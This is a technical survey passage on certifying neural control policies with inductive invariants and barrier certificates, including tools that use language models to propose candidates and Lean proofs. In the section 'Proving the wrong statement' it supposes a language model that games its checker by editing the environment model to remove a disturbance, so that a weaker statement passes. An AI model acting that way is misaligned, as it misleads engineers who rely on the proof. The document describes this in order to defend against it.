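Even with filtering, a single certificate covered only a small area, so the team trained a series of policies, each paired with its own certificate. The first pair brings the deputy into the dock from a small square around the chief. The next pair starts from a larger square and has to reach either the dock or a state that the first certificate covers (V ≤ β). A switching rule picks the innermost pair that covers the spacecraft's starting position, then switches inward from pair to pair.

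When the deputy starts within a metres of the chief along each axis, positions more than a + 1 metres away along either axis count as unsafe, as do speeds above a piecewise linear version of the speed limit. The team ran the final stage of each series five times, with a limit of 12 hours per run. These are some of the results, with times that include the earlier stages:

| Start within (m) | Pairs | Earlier squares (m) | Final stage succeeded | Fastest | Mean |
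|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | none | 5 of 5 | 1.2 h | 1.9 h |
| 3 | 1 | none | 2 of 5 | 1.0 h | 1.8 h |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 of 5 | 2.4 h | 2.6 h |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 of 5 | 1.8 h | 3.0 h |
| 8 | 4 | 2, 4, 6 | 5 of 5 | 4.6 h | 6.3 h |
| 11 | 5 | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 5 of 5 | 5.7 h | 7.7 h |

Single filtered certificates failed in every run at 4 and 5 metres. Unfiltered ones succeeded once in 25 runs, on the smallest square.

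The success rates for the longer series overstate a little how reliably the method works, because they count only the last stage, and each series builds on the fastest successful run of the stage before. The series that reaches 11 metres begins with the 3-metre certificate, which three of five runs failed to produce, and the reported times leave those failures out. Someone who can run five attempts in parallel and keep the first to finish would see times like these, but someone with one machine might wait much longer.

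The area is also modest, as the 11-metre square covers less than 1 per cent of the disc in which the original benchmark starts the deputy. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025), written by a programme that took part in the work, calls the proof state of the art but says it shows that current methods are limited to small observation and action spaces and fairly simple dynamics.

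Other approaches did worse on the same problem. Mandal and colleagues also divided the state space into cells and used Marabou to find which cells the deputy could move between. If the map had no cycles, the deputy could not circle forever. But they still found cycles as they made the cells smaller, and the cycles got longer.

### The choices people made

The loop is automatic once it starts, but a good deal has to be right beforehand. For docking, people chose:

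| Choice | Value |
|---|---|
| Size of the networks | two layers of 20 neurons for the policy and two of 30 for the certificate |
| Regions | the dock, the one-metre border, and the sequence of squares |
| Margins | training asks V to fall by 10⁻⁴ per step, while the verifier asks for 10⁻⁷ |
| Weights in the loss | the falling condition counts ten times as much as the starting condition |
| Training schedule | a learning rate of 0.005 in the first round and 0.0001 after each counterexample |

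The team looked for the smallest networks that would let the loop finish in reasonable time, and chose the other numbers largely by experiment. They have no general method for choosing the sequence of squares and leave that to future work. The sequence affects the running time. The series for 9 metres, which went through 3, 5 and 7, took a mean of 4.4 hours, less than the 8-metre series through 2, 4 and 6.

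In the companion paper on training, the certificate trains alone for a few rounds before the two train together, because a certificate with random weights would pull the policy in random directions. Counterexamples get more weight than ordinary samples. The unsafe region has no outer edge, so the user has to decide how far out to sample it, then check that the spacecraft cannot get beyond that distance.

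### Fixed policies and policies that change

The most consequential choice is whether the loop may change the policy. In the docking work, reinforcement learning produces the initial policy, and the loop then adjusts the policy and certificate together until the loss is zero. That loss contains no reward, so the certified policies are not the product of reinforcement learning alone.

There was good reason to allow this, since no certificate can exist for a policy that breaks the safety limits from an allowed start, however long the training lasts. Before running the loop, the team simulated policies of several sizes 4,000 times each. A policy with two layers of 16 neurons docked every time but obeyed the safety limits in only 30 per cent of runs. One with two layers of 32 neurons obeyed them in 5 per cent.

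Joint training therefore produces some safe policy, but an engineer who has to approve a policy already in use needs to know whether that particular policy is safe, which means certifying it as a fixed policy. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* contrasts joint synthesis with a weaker kind of certificate, which shows only that a suitable action exists in every state and leaves the controller to find that action while running.

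Zhi and colleagues' tool, UniQQ, works with fixed policies and also allows for noisy sensors, so the certificate's conditions have to hold for every possible reading error. If it finds no such certificate in time, it looks for a probabilistic guarantee instead, though this search can also time out. The guarantee needs a function that is never negative, is at least 1 on bad states, and does not rise on average from one step to the next. If the function is 0.05 at the start, at most 5 per cent of runs can ever reach a bad state, because otherwise its average would have risen above 0.05. UniQQ also trains a certificate for a lower bound on this probability and compares both certificates with simulations during training, which tightened the bounds by up to 47.5 per cent. If the guarantee for unlimited time is too weak, UniQQ bounds the probability over a limited number of steps. Zhi and colleagues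 tested the tool on four standard control problems.

Lv and colleagues keep the policy fixed for as long as they can. They start with a certified policy and suppose that a new obstacle appears after deployment. Their software draws a box around the obstacle and leaves both networks unchanged outside it. Inside the box, it proceeds in stages:

1. Keep the policy and repair only the certificate, which reduces to a linear program.
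2. If that fails, adjust the policy and the certificate together.
3. If that fails too, retrain both inside the box.

A further check covers the crossings, so that a run cannot gain in B by passing from one certificate to the other.

The first stage sometimes cannot succeed. In the cart example, if the positions from 0.8 to 0.9 become forbidden, the original policy lets the cart drift there from 0.5 in two steps, so no certificate can prove that policy safe. The rule a = −x would solve the problem by keeping the cart within 0.5 of the middle, but it is a different policy.

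On four benchmarks with five new obstacles, the method restored a proof in every case, taking tens of seconds on average. Retraining from scratch failed in most cases and took 17.3 times as long when it worked. The repaired policies earned 16.2 per cent less reward on average. The method relies on the system's sensors to locate the obstacle correctly.

### Letting the certificate get worse for a few steps

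A certificate that may never rise can be hard to find for a system that swings outward before it settles. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, by Wooding, Zhang and colleagues, relaxes the requirement. For a chosen k and ε:

- B ≤ 0 on initial states, and B > (k − 1)ε on bad states.
- One step raises B by at most ε, from any state where B ≤ (k − 1)ε.
- After k steps, B is no higher than before, from any state where B ≤ 0.

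So B is at or below zero at steps 0, k, 2k and so on. In between it can rise at most k − 1 times, by ε each time, which is not enough to reach a bad state.

Take the rule that sends (x, y) to (2y, 0), and let B = |x| + |y| − 1. From (0, 1) the system moves to (2, 0), which raises B from 0 to 1, so B is not an ordinary certificate. But the next step leads to (0, 0), where B is −1. With k = 2 and ε = 1, B proves that a system starting with |x| + |y| ≤ 1 never gets beyond |x| + |y| = 2. (For k = 2, the one-step condition is needed only where B ≤ 0.)

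An ordinary inductive invariant also exists here, consisting of the diamond |x| + |y| ≤ 1 and the line of points that the system can jump to. The relaxation therefore proves nothing that was unprovable before, but it allows a simple function to replace an awkward set. The verifier's queries become longer because they have to follow the system for k steps. Zhi and colleagues use a similar relaxation and report that it reduced the overall verification effort by 25 per cent on average, so the easier search can outweigh the longer queries.

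#### When nobody has the equations

Wooding and colleagues combine the relaxation with a method for systems whose equations are only partly known. The next state must be a weighted sum of terms such as x₁, x₂ or sin(x₁), and the user must supply a list that contains every term in the true equations. Extra terms do no harm. The software works out the unknown weights from a single recorded run, which must be free of measurement noise and varied enough to tell the terms apart.

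Under these assumptions, the recovered model is exact and the proof is as valid as one based on known equations; otherwise, the proof is about a different system. Suppose someone records the undisturbed cart near the middle of the track and lists x as the only candidate term. The data fit x′ = 0.5x perfectly, and in that model |x| ≤ 2 is an inductive invariant. But the real cart moves from 2 to 2.5, so it leaves this range. The data could not show that a ReLU term was missing, because that term was zero throughout the recording.

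The examples in the paper would not reveal such an error even if the recording covered the right region. The team recorded only as many steps as there were terms (six, five or four). That is the minimum needed to solve for the weights, so some set of weights always fits exactly, whether or not the list of terms is complete. Recording a few extra steps would help check whether it is.

All three examples have two state variables, and none has a neural policy. One is a polynomial system, one is a pendulum under a simple feedback rule, and one is a deliberately awkward mix of exponentials and sines. For the last, a certificate with four hidden neurons passed on the second attempt. The team showed that each of their certificates fails the ordinary conditions. Ordinary certificates may still exist for these systems, because a function trained to meet looser conditions won't necessarily meet stricter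 ones. The team reports that the relaxed search generally took fewer rounds, but gives no figures.

### One network for the invariant and for progress

A reach-while-avoid certificate proves one kind of property, that a system reaches its goal while avoiding unsafe states. *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to any property that temporal logic can express, such as "every request stays pending until someone answers it". The paper covers reactive systems in general, meaning systems that respond to inputs indefinitely, and tests its method on digital hardware.

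They first translate the property into a small automaton that runs alongside the system and marks certain states. A run violates the property exactly when it can pass through marked states infinitely often. The certificate is a network V with whole-number outputs and a threshold κ:

- V ≤ κ in every initial state.
- From any state with V ≤ κ, V does not rise, and if the state is marked, V falls by at least 1.

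The states with V ≤ κ are the invariant, and V measures progress. Since the hardware has finitely many states, V has a lowest value, so no run can pass through marked states forever. In the paper's example, a signal must stay on until a counter reaches 60. V starts at 61 and falls by one at each tick. States in which the signal has turned off too early would let a run pass through marked states forever, but they lie outside the invariant.

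The learner also differs from those above in using a mixed-integer solver instead of gradient descent to choose the weights. This is possible because the certificate's neurons have only two possible outputs. The loop starts with no samples and collects only counterexamples. If the solver finds that no weights in the allowed range fit them, the software adds a neuron and tries again, up to five times. Apart from the occasional crash or numerical error in the solver, a learning step fails only when no such weights exist. Growing the network raised the share of tasks solved from 48 per cent with linear functions alone to 87 per cent with the full method.

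The benchmark has 634 tasks with a limit of five hours each. These are the numbers solved by the new method and by three established hardware checkers:

| Property | Tasks | Neural certificate | nuXmv | rIC3 | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 206 | 190 | 206 | 196 | 206 |
| Liveness only | 219 | 192 | 180 | 110 | 78 |
| Both | 209 | 172 | 154 | 129 | 96 |

On the combined tasks, the method was at least 100 times faster than the best other tool in 43 per cent of cases. On safety alone, where the certificate only has to be an invariant, the older tools did slightly better.

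The eleven designs are textbook circuits such as a delay counter, a display controller and a serial transmitter, and none of the tasks contains a neural policy. If one did, each step of the system would include the policy's arithmetic, so the solver that checks the certificate would have to reason about the policy and the neural certificate together. The results therefore support using neural networks as invariants, but they do not show how well this learner and checker would handle a trained policy.

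## Language models as a source of candidate invariants

Each method described so far requires an expert to guess something, such as the degree of a polynomial, the directions of a polyhedron's faces or the size of a certificate network. Experts usually guess by analogy with systems they have seen before. A language model can guess in a similar way because its training text includes many worked examples from control theory. It can also skip choosing a template and propose a complete candidate, including its numerical values, for a checker to test.

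As with any other proposer, a wrong guess from a language model cannot produce a false proof, because the checker tests only the candidate, not the model's reasoning. This assumes that the model cannot influence what is being checked, which existing tools enforce to different degrees.

### Templates from a prompt

Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025), in *BarrierBench*, collected 100 systems with one to eight state variables, each with a starting region and an unsafe region. In 68 of them, the language model has to write a formula for the controller as well as a barrier certificate. Their software works like this:

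1. It searches a database of solved problems for a similar one and adds it to the prompt as an example.
2. The language model writes a certificate, and a controller if the problem needs one.
3. The software tests the certificate on 5,000 sampled states and discards it if any of them breaks a condition.
4. SMT solvers check the conditions for all states.
5. If a condition fails, the language model gets the counterexample and tries a repair. The first two repairs adjust the numbers, and the next two may add or remove terms.

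After four failed repairs, the model tries a certificate of a different shape, up to five shapes in all. With Claude Sonnet 4, the software solved 90 of the 100 problems, compared with 41 for a single prompt with no example or retry. With ChatGPT-4o, it solved 46, compared with 17 for the single prompt. Most of Claude's gain came from feedback. Its first attempt, with an example in the prompt, solved 49 problems, eight more than the single prompt. The other 41 successes needed a repair or a new shape.

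Many of the problems are easy, though. In one of the paper's examples, every step shrinks the distance from the origin to a hundredth of its previous value, so any disc around the origin that contains the starting states and avoids the unsafe region is an invariant. In another, the controller can act on each of the four variables separately and without limit, so it can cancel the system's own dynamics and drive every variable to zero. When another team later screened the benchmark, it dropped 54 of the 100 systems as too simple or redundant, including all nine with five or more variables.

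The checking step is also not fully independent of the language model. Some solvers cannot handle sines and cosines, so the software, which a language model guides, may substitute a polynomial. Suppose x changes at the rate sin x, and the candidate is |x| ≤ 3. At x = 3 the true rate is about 0.14, so the state leaves the set. The common approximation x − x³/6 gives −1.5 there, so a solver working on the polynomial would confirm a false invariant. None of the 90 certificates is necessarily wrong, but where the software used an approximation, the proof covers the real system only if someone also bounds the error.

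### Proofs that the solvers cannot finish

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original formulas and adds Lean as a second checker. Lean is a proof assistant in which a small trusted program checks every step of a written proof. The benchmark has 105 problems with one to ten state variables. Of these, 54 require a safety proof, 13 an invariant set, and 38 a proof that the system settles at a resting point.

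The language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, proposes up to five candidate invariants per problem. Each condition normally goes to SMT solvers for 30 seconds. If they can't decide or express it, the language model writes a Lean proof and revises it up to six times in response to compiler errors.

One of the safety problems has two variables, x₁ and x₂, and two control inputs limited to between −1 and 1. Runs start within 0.6 of the origin, and the unsafe region is a disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). The language model proposed the unit disc as the invariant, with −x₁/(1 + x₁²) and −x₂/(1 + x₂²) as the control inputs. The solvers quickly confirmed that the inputs stay within their limits, and that the disc contains all the starting points and does not overlap the unsafe region.

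The remaining condition was that the state moves inward everywhere on the unit circle. This condition contains a cosine, and the only suitable solver timed out. The Lean proof bounds the rate at which 1 − x₁² − x₂² rises. On the circle, the control inputs contribute at least 1 to this rate and the other terms subtract at most 0.7, so the rate is at least 0.3. The first two attempts at the proof failed because of a missing lemma name and a syntax error, and the third passed.

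LLM2Cert solved 81 of the 105 problems. These are the results with parts of it removed:

| Version | Solved |
|---|---|
| Full | 81 |
| First candidate only, both checkers | 63 |
| Lean only, with feedback | 60 |
| SMT solvers only, with feedback | 57 |

Lean helps most with formulas that are not polynomials. Given 15 minutes per condition, the solvers alone could confirm all 41 of the successful certificates for polynomial systems, but only 18 of the 40 others. More detailed feedback also helped the language model repair proofs. Of 26 Lean proofs that failed at first, it repaired one when told only that the proof had failed, 17 when shown the raw error messages, and 21 when the software sorted the messages and looked up similar lemma names.

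Cao and colleagues also ran five existing tools on the 51 problems that at least one of them could accept. Together these tools solved 19, and LLM2Cert solved 40. LLM2Cert also solved eight of the ten problems that Taheri and colleagues' software had failed to solve, though its use of a newer language model may partly explain this. It solved 66 of the 80 problems from the literature and 15 of the 25 that the team added, most of which have at least five variables.

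### A small model trained on certificates

The language models above are large and general. Ren and Zhao (2026), in *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate*, instead trained a model with only 0.6 billion parameters for this one task. There was no collection of systems with known certificates to train on, so they built 100,000 examples backwards. They picked a random polynomial B and then constructed a system for which B is a certificate:

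f(x) = −∇B(x) + S(x)∇B(x).

The first term moves the state in the direction where B falls fastest. Because the matrix S is skew-symmetric, the second term moves the state only along curves where B stays constant. For example, if B = x² + y² − 1, the first term moves the state towards the centre and the second rotates it around the centre. The starting region is then placed where B is lowest and the unsafe region where B is high.

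They tested the model on 1,000 new systems from the same generator. It wrote one certificate for each, and a sum-of-squares solver checked it. For comparison they ran *Fossil 2.0*, which trains a neural certificate for each system, and PENBMI, a numerical optimiser:

| State variables | Language model | Fossil 2.0 | PENBMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6% | 95.2% | 54.8% |
| 3 | 61.6% | 73.9% | 38.8% |
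| 4 | 50.8% | 41.7% | 24.8% |
| 5 | 50.0% | 24.3% | 27.2% |

The language model took 1.8 seconds per system on average, compared with 14 for Fossil and 25 for PENBMI, not counting the time to train the language model. Its advantage at four and five variables is interesting, but the test favours it because it was trained on 100,000 systems from the same generator. The paper reports only one success on a system from outside the generator, a three-variable system from the literature. The solver also uses floating-point arithmetic, so its results are weaker evidence than an exact proof.

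### What happens with a trained policy

None of these benchmarks contains a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning:

| | BarrierBench | LLM2Cert | Ren and Zhao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 100 | 105 | 1,000 |
| State variables | 1 to 8 | 1 to 10 | 2 to 5 |
| What the language model sees | known equations | known equations | known polynomial equations |
| Trained policies | none | none | none |
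| Solved | 90 | 81 | 610 |

As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have used a language model to find invariants for a neural controller. The nearest case is a pendulum in LLM2Cert's benchmark. Its controller is in effect a network with one neuron, which computes the control input 20·tanh(−23.29θ − 5.27ω) from the angle θ and angular velocity ω.

 

The success rates probably won't carry over to networks of realistic size, because guessing a good invariant depends on having readable equations. Anyone who sees ReLU(x − 1.5) in the cart's policy can guess that x = 1.5 is an important boundary. Aurora's network has 1,440 weights between its inputs and its hidden layer alone, and no single weight marks such a boundary. The checkers would also have to change, because SMT solvers stall on networks of modest size. In many of the benchmark problems, the language model chose the controller,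 whereas an engineer with a trained policy needs a proof about that policy.

Leaving the weights out of the prompt may work better. The prompt would contain only the physics and the safety property, and the language model would propose an invariant, such as the stopping-distance rule for cruise control. A network verifier would then check the policy against the invariant and return any states where the policy breaks it. All the parts of this loop exist. But a safe policy can fail the check against a correct rule, so the language model would have to adapt its proposals to the policy using only the returned states, which are lists of numbers.

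### Loops with several phases

Research on invariants for ordinary program loops is more advanced, and these invariants must meet much the same three conditions. *LimICE* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds an invariant one conjunct at a time. A language model suggests small pieces, a search combines them, and an SMT solver checks each new conjunct. In Bradley's program, which repeatedly adds x to y and 1 to x, such a tool could first accept x ≥ 0, which is inductive on its own, and then y ≥ 1, which is inductive given x ≥ 0.

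LimICE solved 349 of 367 loops with linear arithmetic, in 15 seconds on average, and 47 of 50 with nonlinear arithmetic, in 9 seconds on average. Tools without a language model solved at least 86 fewer linear loops and at least 27 fewer nonlinear ones. With a much smaller language model of 7 billion parameters, LimICE solved 326 linear loops and 32 nonlinear ones.

Loops that change their behaviour partway through are harder. *Compositional Loop Invariant Inference for Multiphase Programs via Structured Neurosymbolic Reasoning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which x and w start at 0 and every pass adds 1 to x. Each pass also adds 1 to w while x is below z, and subtracts 2 from w after that. For the second phase, the language model generated the candidate w = −2(x − z). If z is 3, this formula gives w = 0 at x = 3, but w is actually 3 at that point. The solver returned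 this case as a counterexample. The tool, CLOVER, traced it to the second phase and requested a new formula for that phase only. After four repairs, it had the correct formula, w = 3z − 2x.

CLOVER solved 35 of 54 loops of this kind. The next-best tool that uses a language model solved 29, and the best tool without one solved 22. On standard loops, CLOVER solved 355 of 366.

This weakness matters for neural policies because a ReLU network behaves like a program with very many phases. CLOVER asks about each phase separately, which would be infeasible for Aurora, whose 48 neurons allow up to 2⁴⁸ combinations of active and inactive neurons.

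Language models have also worked well on hardware and distributed protocols. In *Large Lemma Miners*, Peled, Kroening and colleagues (2025) found correct inductive arguments for 90 per cent of their hardware problems, counting a problem as solved if any of their prompting setups worked. *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (2026) presents a tool in which a language model proposes conditions and the IC3 algorithm directs the search. Language-model agents that ran the search unattended were slow and stopped too early.

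### Proving the wrong statement

Language models can now write machine-checked proofs quickly. Cao and colleagues report that LLM2Cert took an average of about eight minutes per solved problem, including any Lean proofs. But a person still has to decide whether the proved statement is the one users need. For example, a proof that a program cannot crash on inputs up to a set size does not cover larger inputs.

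A language model that keeps trying until a proof succeeds may also prove an easier statement than its user intended. If it can edit the cart's environment model, for example, it can delete the disturbance. The set |x| ≤ 1.8 is then inductive, because an undisturbed cart at 1.8 stays there. The checker would accept the proof, but the disturbance could still move the real cart from 1.8 to 2.3 in one step.

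Cao and colleagues prevent this by fixing the equations, the candidate and the theorem before the proof begins. The language model can write only the proof. The software rejects any proof that contains Lean's placeholder for a missing step or relies on an extra axiom. The team also proved in Lean that their certificate conditions imply safety or stability.

These locks do not help if the statement was wrong from the start, and some published problems contain such errors. One of the systems that Cao and colleagues took from the literature was supposed to settle at the origin, but its controller did not hold it there. The original check left out a disc of radius 0.1 around the origin, so it could not detect this. Another system depends only on the differences between three angles. Turning all three by the same amount gives a line of resting points, so the system cannot settle at one particular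 point from every nearby state. Cao and colleagues had to reformulate both problems.

Older tools often relax the conditions in similar ways, or accept approximate answers from a solver. The five existing tools solved 19 problems by their own standards, but only 11 of those solutions passed under the exact conditions.

Even an exact statement can be weaker than it sounds. Cao et al. and Ren and Zhao both call a system safe if no run reaches the unsafe region while staying inside the modelled domain. Under this definition, a drone that leaves the modelled area and comes back into a forbidden corner would count as safe. In a sample training entry that Ren and Zhao print, part of the starting region lies outside the domain, so runs from there count as safe whatever they do.

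Another loophole is that the invariant can be very small. In 11 of LLM2Cert's 13 invariant-set problems, the specification includes no starting region, so a tiny set around a resting point would count as a solution. A proof based on such a set would be nearly useless for a policy that has to work from many starting positions.

An engineer can easily catch some of these mistakes by running the same check on a policy known to violate the property. If the answer is still UNSAT, the formula is wrong. This would probably have exposed the faulty Aurora proofs, since Eliyahu and colleagues already had a run in which Aurora broke one of the two properties. Such a test can't show that the cart's disturbance stays below 0.5, which requires measurements on the track.

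## Why automation fails on large state spaces

Most of the trained policies that have been proved safe for unlimited time control systems with two to four state variables, while a walking robot has dozens and a power grid has thousands. Faster computers alone won't close this gap, because several separate obstacles cause it and removing one usually leaves the others in place.

### What the hardness results imply

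Finding inductive invariants is undecidable in general, which means that no algorithm can determine for every system whether a suitable one exists. A suitable invariant exists exactly when the system is safe, because the reachable states of a safe system form one. With unlimited numerical precision, a neural network in a loop can simulate any computer program. If "the program has halted" is the bad state, a general method for finding invariants would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved undecidable in 1936.

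Although the general problem is undecidable, a particular policy may be easy to verify. The cart, for example, has an invariant that takes one line to check. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a deployed policy can receive only finitely many inputs. Aurora's 30 inputs, at 32 bits each, allow 2⁹⁶⁰ combinations, or about 10²⁸⁹. An algorithm could in principle list them all, so the problem is decidable but no easier. Restricting the search to invariants of one shape, called a template, can help more. For a ReLU policy with linear dynamics, an algorithm can decide whether any box is a suitable invariant, but if none is, the system may still be safe. In practice, undecidability rules out a tool that always finishes with the right answer, so tools have time limits and leave some policies undecided.

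The other result, noted by Mandal and colleagues, is that answering a single verification query about a piecewise-linear network is NP-complete. Software can always answer such a query in finite time, and a violating input is quick to check, but every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

The worst case depends on the number of inputs as well as the number of neurons. Each neuron in the first layer switches on or off along a flat boundary in the input space. With two inputs, these boundaries are lines, and 48 lines divide a plane into at most 1,177 regions. A first layer of 48 neurons therefore has at most that many on-off combinations, far fewer than 2⁴⁸. With Aurora's 30 inputs, the limit is about 97 per cent of 2⁴⁸, or roughly 270 trillion. This helps explain how Zhou and Tripakis could verify networks with 1,024 neurons per layer in a maze with two variables, and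 why a much smaller network with many inputs can be harder to verify.

### Splitting multiplies with every variable

The divided check needed eight intervals for the cart's single variable. Dividing each variable into eight intervals gives 64 boxes for two variables, 4,096 for four, and about 10²⁷ for Aurora's 30. At a billion boxes per second, checking all of Aurora's boxes would take about 39 billion years.

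Software can avoid some of this by splitting only where it has to. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) found that the finest splitting occurred where the certificate or its condition on steps was close to zero. Elsewhere, large regions could be verified without being split. But this helps less as the dimension rises, because more of the space lies near an edge. In a grid with eight pieces per variable, 44 per cent of the boxes touch the outer edge in two dimensions, 68 per cent in four, and 99.98 per cent in 30.

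The computation required can grow sharply even for small models. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* tests Fossil 2.0, which trains neural certificates, on population models with increasing numbers of species. Fossil certified the two-species model in 47.5 seconds but found no certificate for the three-species model within 12 hours. Another method, based on dense sampling, needed a million samples for two species and ran out of memory at 50 species.

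### Errors that build up over steps

Methods that compute reachable states forward also accumulate errors, because each step starts from the errors of the previous one. Suppose a tool bounds the cart's position and action separately. From |x| ≤ 0.5, the action is at most 0.25 in size and the disturbance at most 0.5, so the tool computes a limit of 1.25 on |x| after one step. The true limit is 0.75. After two steps the computed limit is 2.375, which includes bad states, while the true limit is 0.875. The gap grows because the tool multiplies the position bound by 1.5 at each step before adding the disturbance, although the cart's actual motion halves it.

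Checking an inductive invariant introduces this kind of error only once, because the check covers a single step. But the check requires a candidate invariant, and reachability methods are attractive because they don't need one. Mandal and colleagues tried three reachability methods on the spacecraft docking problem, and all three failed.

The forward method computes a set that contains every state the deputy can be in after k steps, then after another k, and so on, until one set fits inside the docking square. The team could not find a sequence of sets that ended inside the square. The square is only 0.7 metres wide, so the sets would have had to become very small even though each approximation adds states the deputy cannot reach.

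The backward method starts from the dock. It searches for a set of states that all lead into the dock within k steps, then for a set that leads into the first, and so on until the sets cover the starting positions. The software may include only states that certainly lead inwards, so each approximation leaves out some good states. Computing a large enough set at each stage proved difficult.

The third method was the map of cells in which the team kept finding cycles. If a cell appeared to lead back to itself, the deputy could seem to stay there forever, so the team had to prevent this. In most cells, they kept one component of the velocity from changing sign, because a spacecraft that always moves left, for example, must eventually leave the cell. Where the sign could change, they made the velocity range so narrow, about 0.0004 metres per second, that the deputy's velocity was certain to leave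 it.

Longer cycles remained, and every cell had a path out of the region. One of these paths begins about 5 metres from the chief along each axis and comes within 2.4 metres. Then the vertical velocity changes sign, and the path climbs to more than 8.5 metres. The deputy does not fly like this under the real policy. The map records only which cell the deputy is in, not its position within the cell. At less than 0.09 metres per second, a spacecraft needs at least 17 seconds to cross a cell 1.56 metres wide, but on the map it can enter at one edge and leave at the opposite edge one step later. Smaller cells reduce this error, but with four variables they require much more computation, and the team replaced the grid with certificates.

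### Shapes that miss most of the safe states

A safe system may have no invariant of the chosen shape. Suppose each step rotates the state (x, y) by 45 degrees around the origin, every run starts within 1 of the origin, and states more than 1.3 from the origin are unsafe. The system is safe because rotation doesn't change the distance from the origin. But every box that contains the starting disc also contains the corner (1, 1), which is unsafe at a distance of about 1.41, so no box will work however long the search runs. A regular octagon does work, because its corners are only about 1.08 from the origin and the rotation maps it onto itself.

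Even when a simple shape is inductive, it may cover very little of the safe region. If the safe states form a ball, the largest box inside it fills 64 per cent of the ball in two dimensions, 0.4 per cent in ten, and about three billionths in 30. A proof for that box would be correct but almost useless for a policy that starts outside it.

Describing an invariant with a more flexible shape requires finding more parameters. One of Vertovec and colleagues' benchmarks has only two variables, yet a standard optimisation method reportedly finds no polynomial barrier certificate for it below degree 6. A degree-6 polynomial can have 28 terms in two variables and 1,947,792 in 30. Neural certificates avoid this growth in the number of terms, but they require verifying the certificate network as well as the policy.

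### Memory and images

A policy that cannot observe the full state has to use past observations. Aurora does this with a window, which turns three statistics into 30 inputs. A recurrent policy instead keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates after every observation. An inductive invariant for the loop then has to constrain these numbers along with the physical state, and they have no obvious meaning to help a person guess the invariant.

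Most combinations of hidden numbers never occur, and a method that allows them all gives misleading results. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured this on policies that steer through a grid with obstacles. They counted how often a policy chose an action that leads to a collision, first over random hidden states and then over those that seemed feasible. To judge feasibility, they recorded hidden states during training and taught a classifier to recognise similar ones. They also ran an exact method with the same classifier:

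| Grid | Hidden numbers | Violations, all hidden states | Violations, feasible only | Exact method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 23.87% | 1.42% | 1.43%, in 216 s |
| 8 × 8 | 8 | 21.24% | 13.37% | 13.01%, in 1,051 s |
| 16 × 16 | 12 | 4.94% | 0.79% | no result in 45 minutes |

On the smallest grid, the unfiltered violation rate was about 17 times too high. The exact method failed on a recurrent network with a hidden state of only 12 numbers, which is very small for such a network. Marzari and Marchesini prove that computing the exact share of violations is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem. Researchers generally believe that counting solutions is harder than finding one.

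The sampling method takes a few hundredths of a second, but it gives a weaker result. It estimates how often single decisions go wrong in a given situation, and no finite sample can show that this rate is exactly zero. For the largest grid, the estimate is 0.79 per cent, with an error margin of 2.61 percentage points at 99 per cent confidence, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 3.4 per cent. The method also relies on the recorded hidden states to represent those the policy will have in use.

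Even a small greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels gives a policy 7,056 inputs. The invariant can describe the machine's position and speed instead of the pixels, but the proof then needs a model of which images the camera can produce in each state, in any light or weather. An exact model is rarely available, and a loose one allows so many images that the policy could choose almost any action.

### Systems that preserve order

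Most of the splitting is unnecessary if a system is monotone, meaning that raising a state variable or an input never lowers any variable in the next state. The cart is monotone, even with its flaw, because x + π(x) always rises with x. The step from |x| ≤ 1.2 that goes furthest right therefore starts at the rightmost position with the strongest push to the right. It ends at 1.1, so no step goes too far right. A second calculation covers the left side. These two calculations replace the eight intervals of the divided check, and they also work for |x| ≤ 1, where the divided check never finishes.

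In a monotone system with thousands of variables, the upper corner of a box still gives a limit for every state in it. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (November 2026) uses this to train neural certificates from a simulator, without the system's equations. The certificate network is monotone by construction. The training loss covers the corners of a finite set of boxes, so a loss of zero is a proof and no network verifier is needed.

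The largest example is a network of 13,659 coupled oscillators based on a test case for power grids. The angles start below π/16 and must never exceed π/8. The software trained a controller and a certificate together in 787 seconds, with 13,666 simulator queries. It also certified a motorway model with 1,000 sections, in which traffic density starts at no more than 5 and must never exceed 40 in any section. That took 542 seconds and 151,001 queries.

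These numbers depend on three conditions. The first is that the unsafe set is upper-closed, meaning that if a state is unsafe, every state with equal or higher values is unsafe too. Limits on density or drug concentration meet this condition, but an obstacle does not, because a drone that has flown past it is safe again.

The second is monotonicity itself, which many control policies break. For example, if a policy accelerates a vehicle back towards the middle, a higher position leads to a lower next velocity, so the system is not monotone. Reversing the sign of the velocity does not help, because a higher velocity would then lead to a lower position. The docking policy almost certainly has this problem. In theory, one can embed any system in a larger monotone one, but the larger system can include behaviour that the original cannot produce. All the benchmarks were already monotone.

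The third condition is that the number of boxes does not grow with the dimension. The paper's proof that the number of queries grows only linearly assumes this, but it can be hard to achieve. In a traffic model with just two variables, four boxes were too few for an ordinary one-step certificate, and the software needed 103,000. For the motorway with 1,000 sections, it instead used a relaxed condition spanning 50,000 consecutive steps. Simulating many steps takes little computation here because only the extreme runs matter.

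### Faster checks for neural barrier functions

Vertovec and colleagues make the checking step faster without assuming monotonicity. They verify control barrier functions, which guarantee that from every state in a set, some allowed control input keeps the system inside. With B ≥ 0 inside the set, the condition for a system that moves continuously is

∇B(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + αB(x) ≥ 0 for some allowed u,

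where f describes the motion without control, g describes the effect of the control input u, and α is a positive constant. B may fall, but only slowly when it is close to zero.

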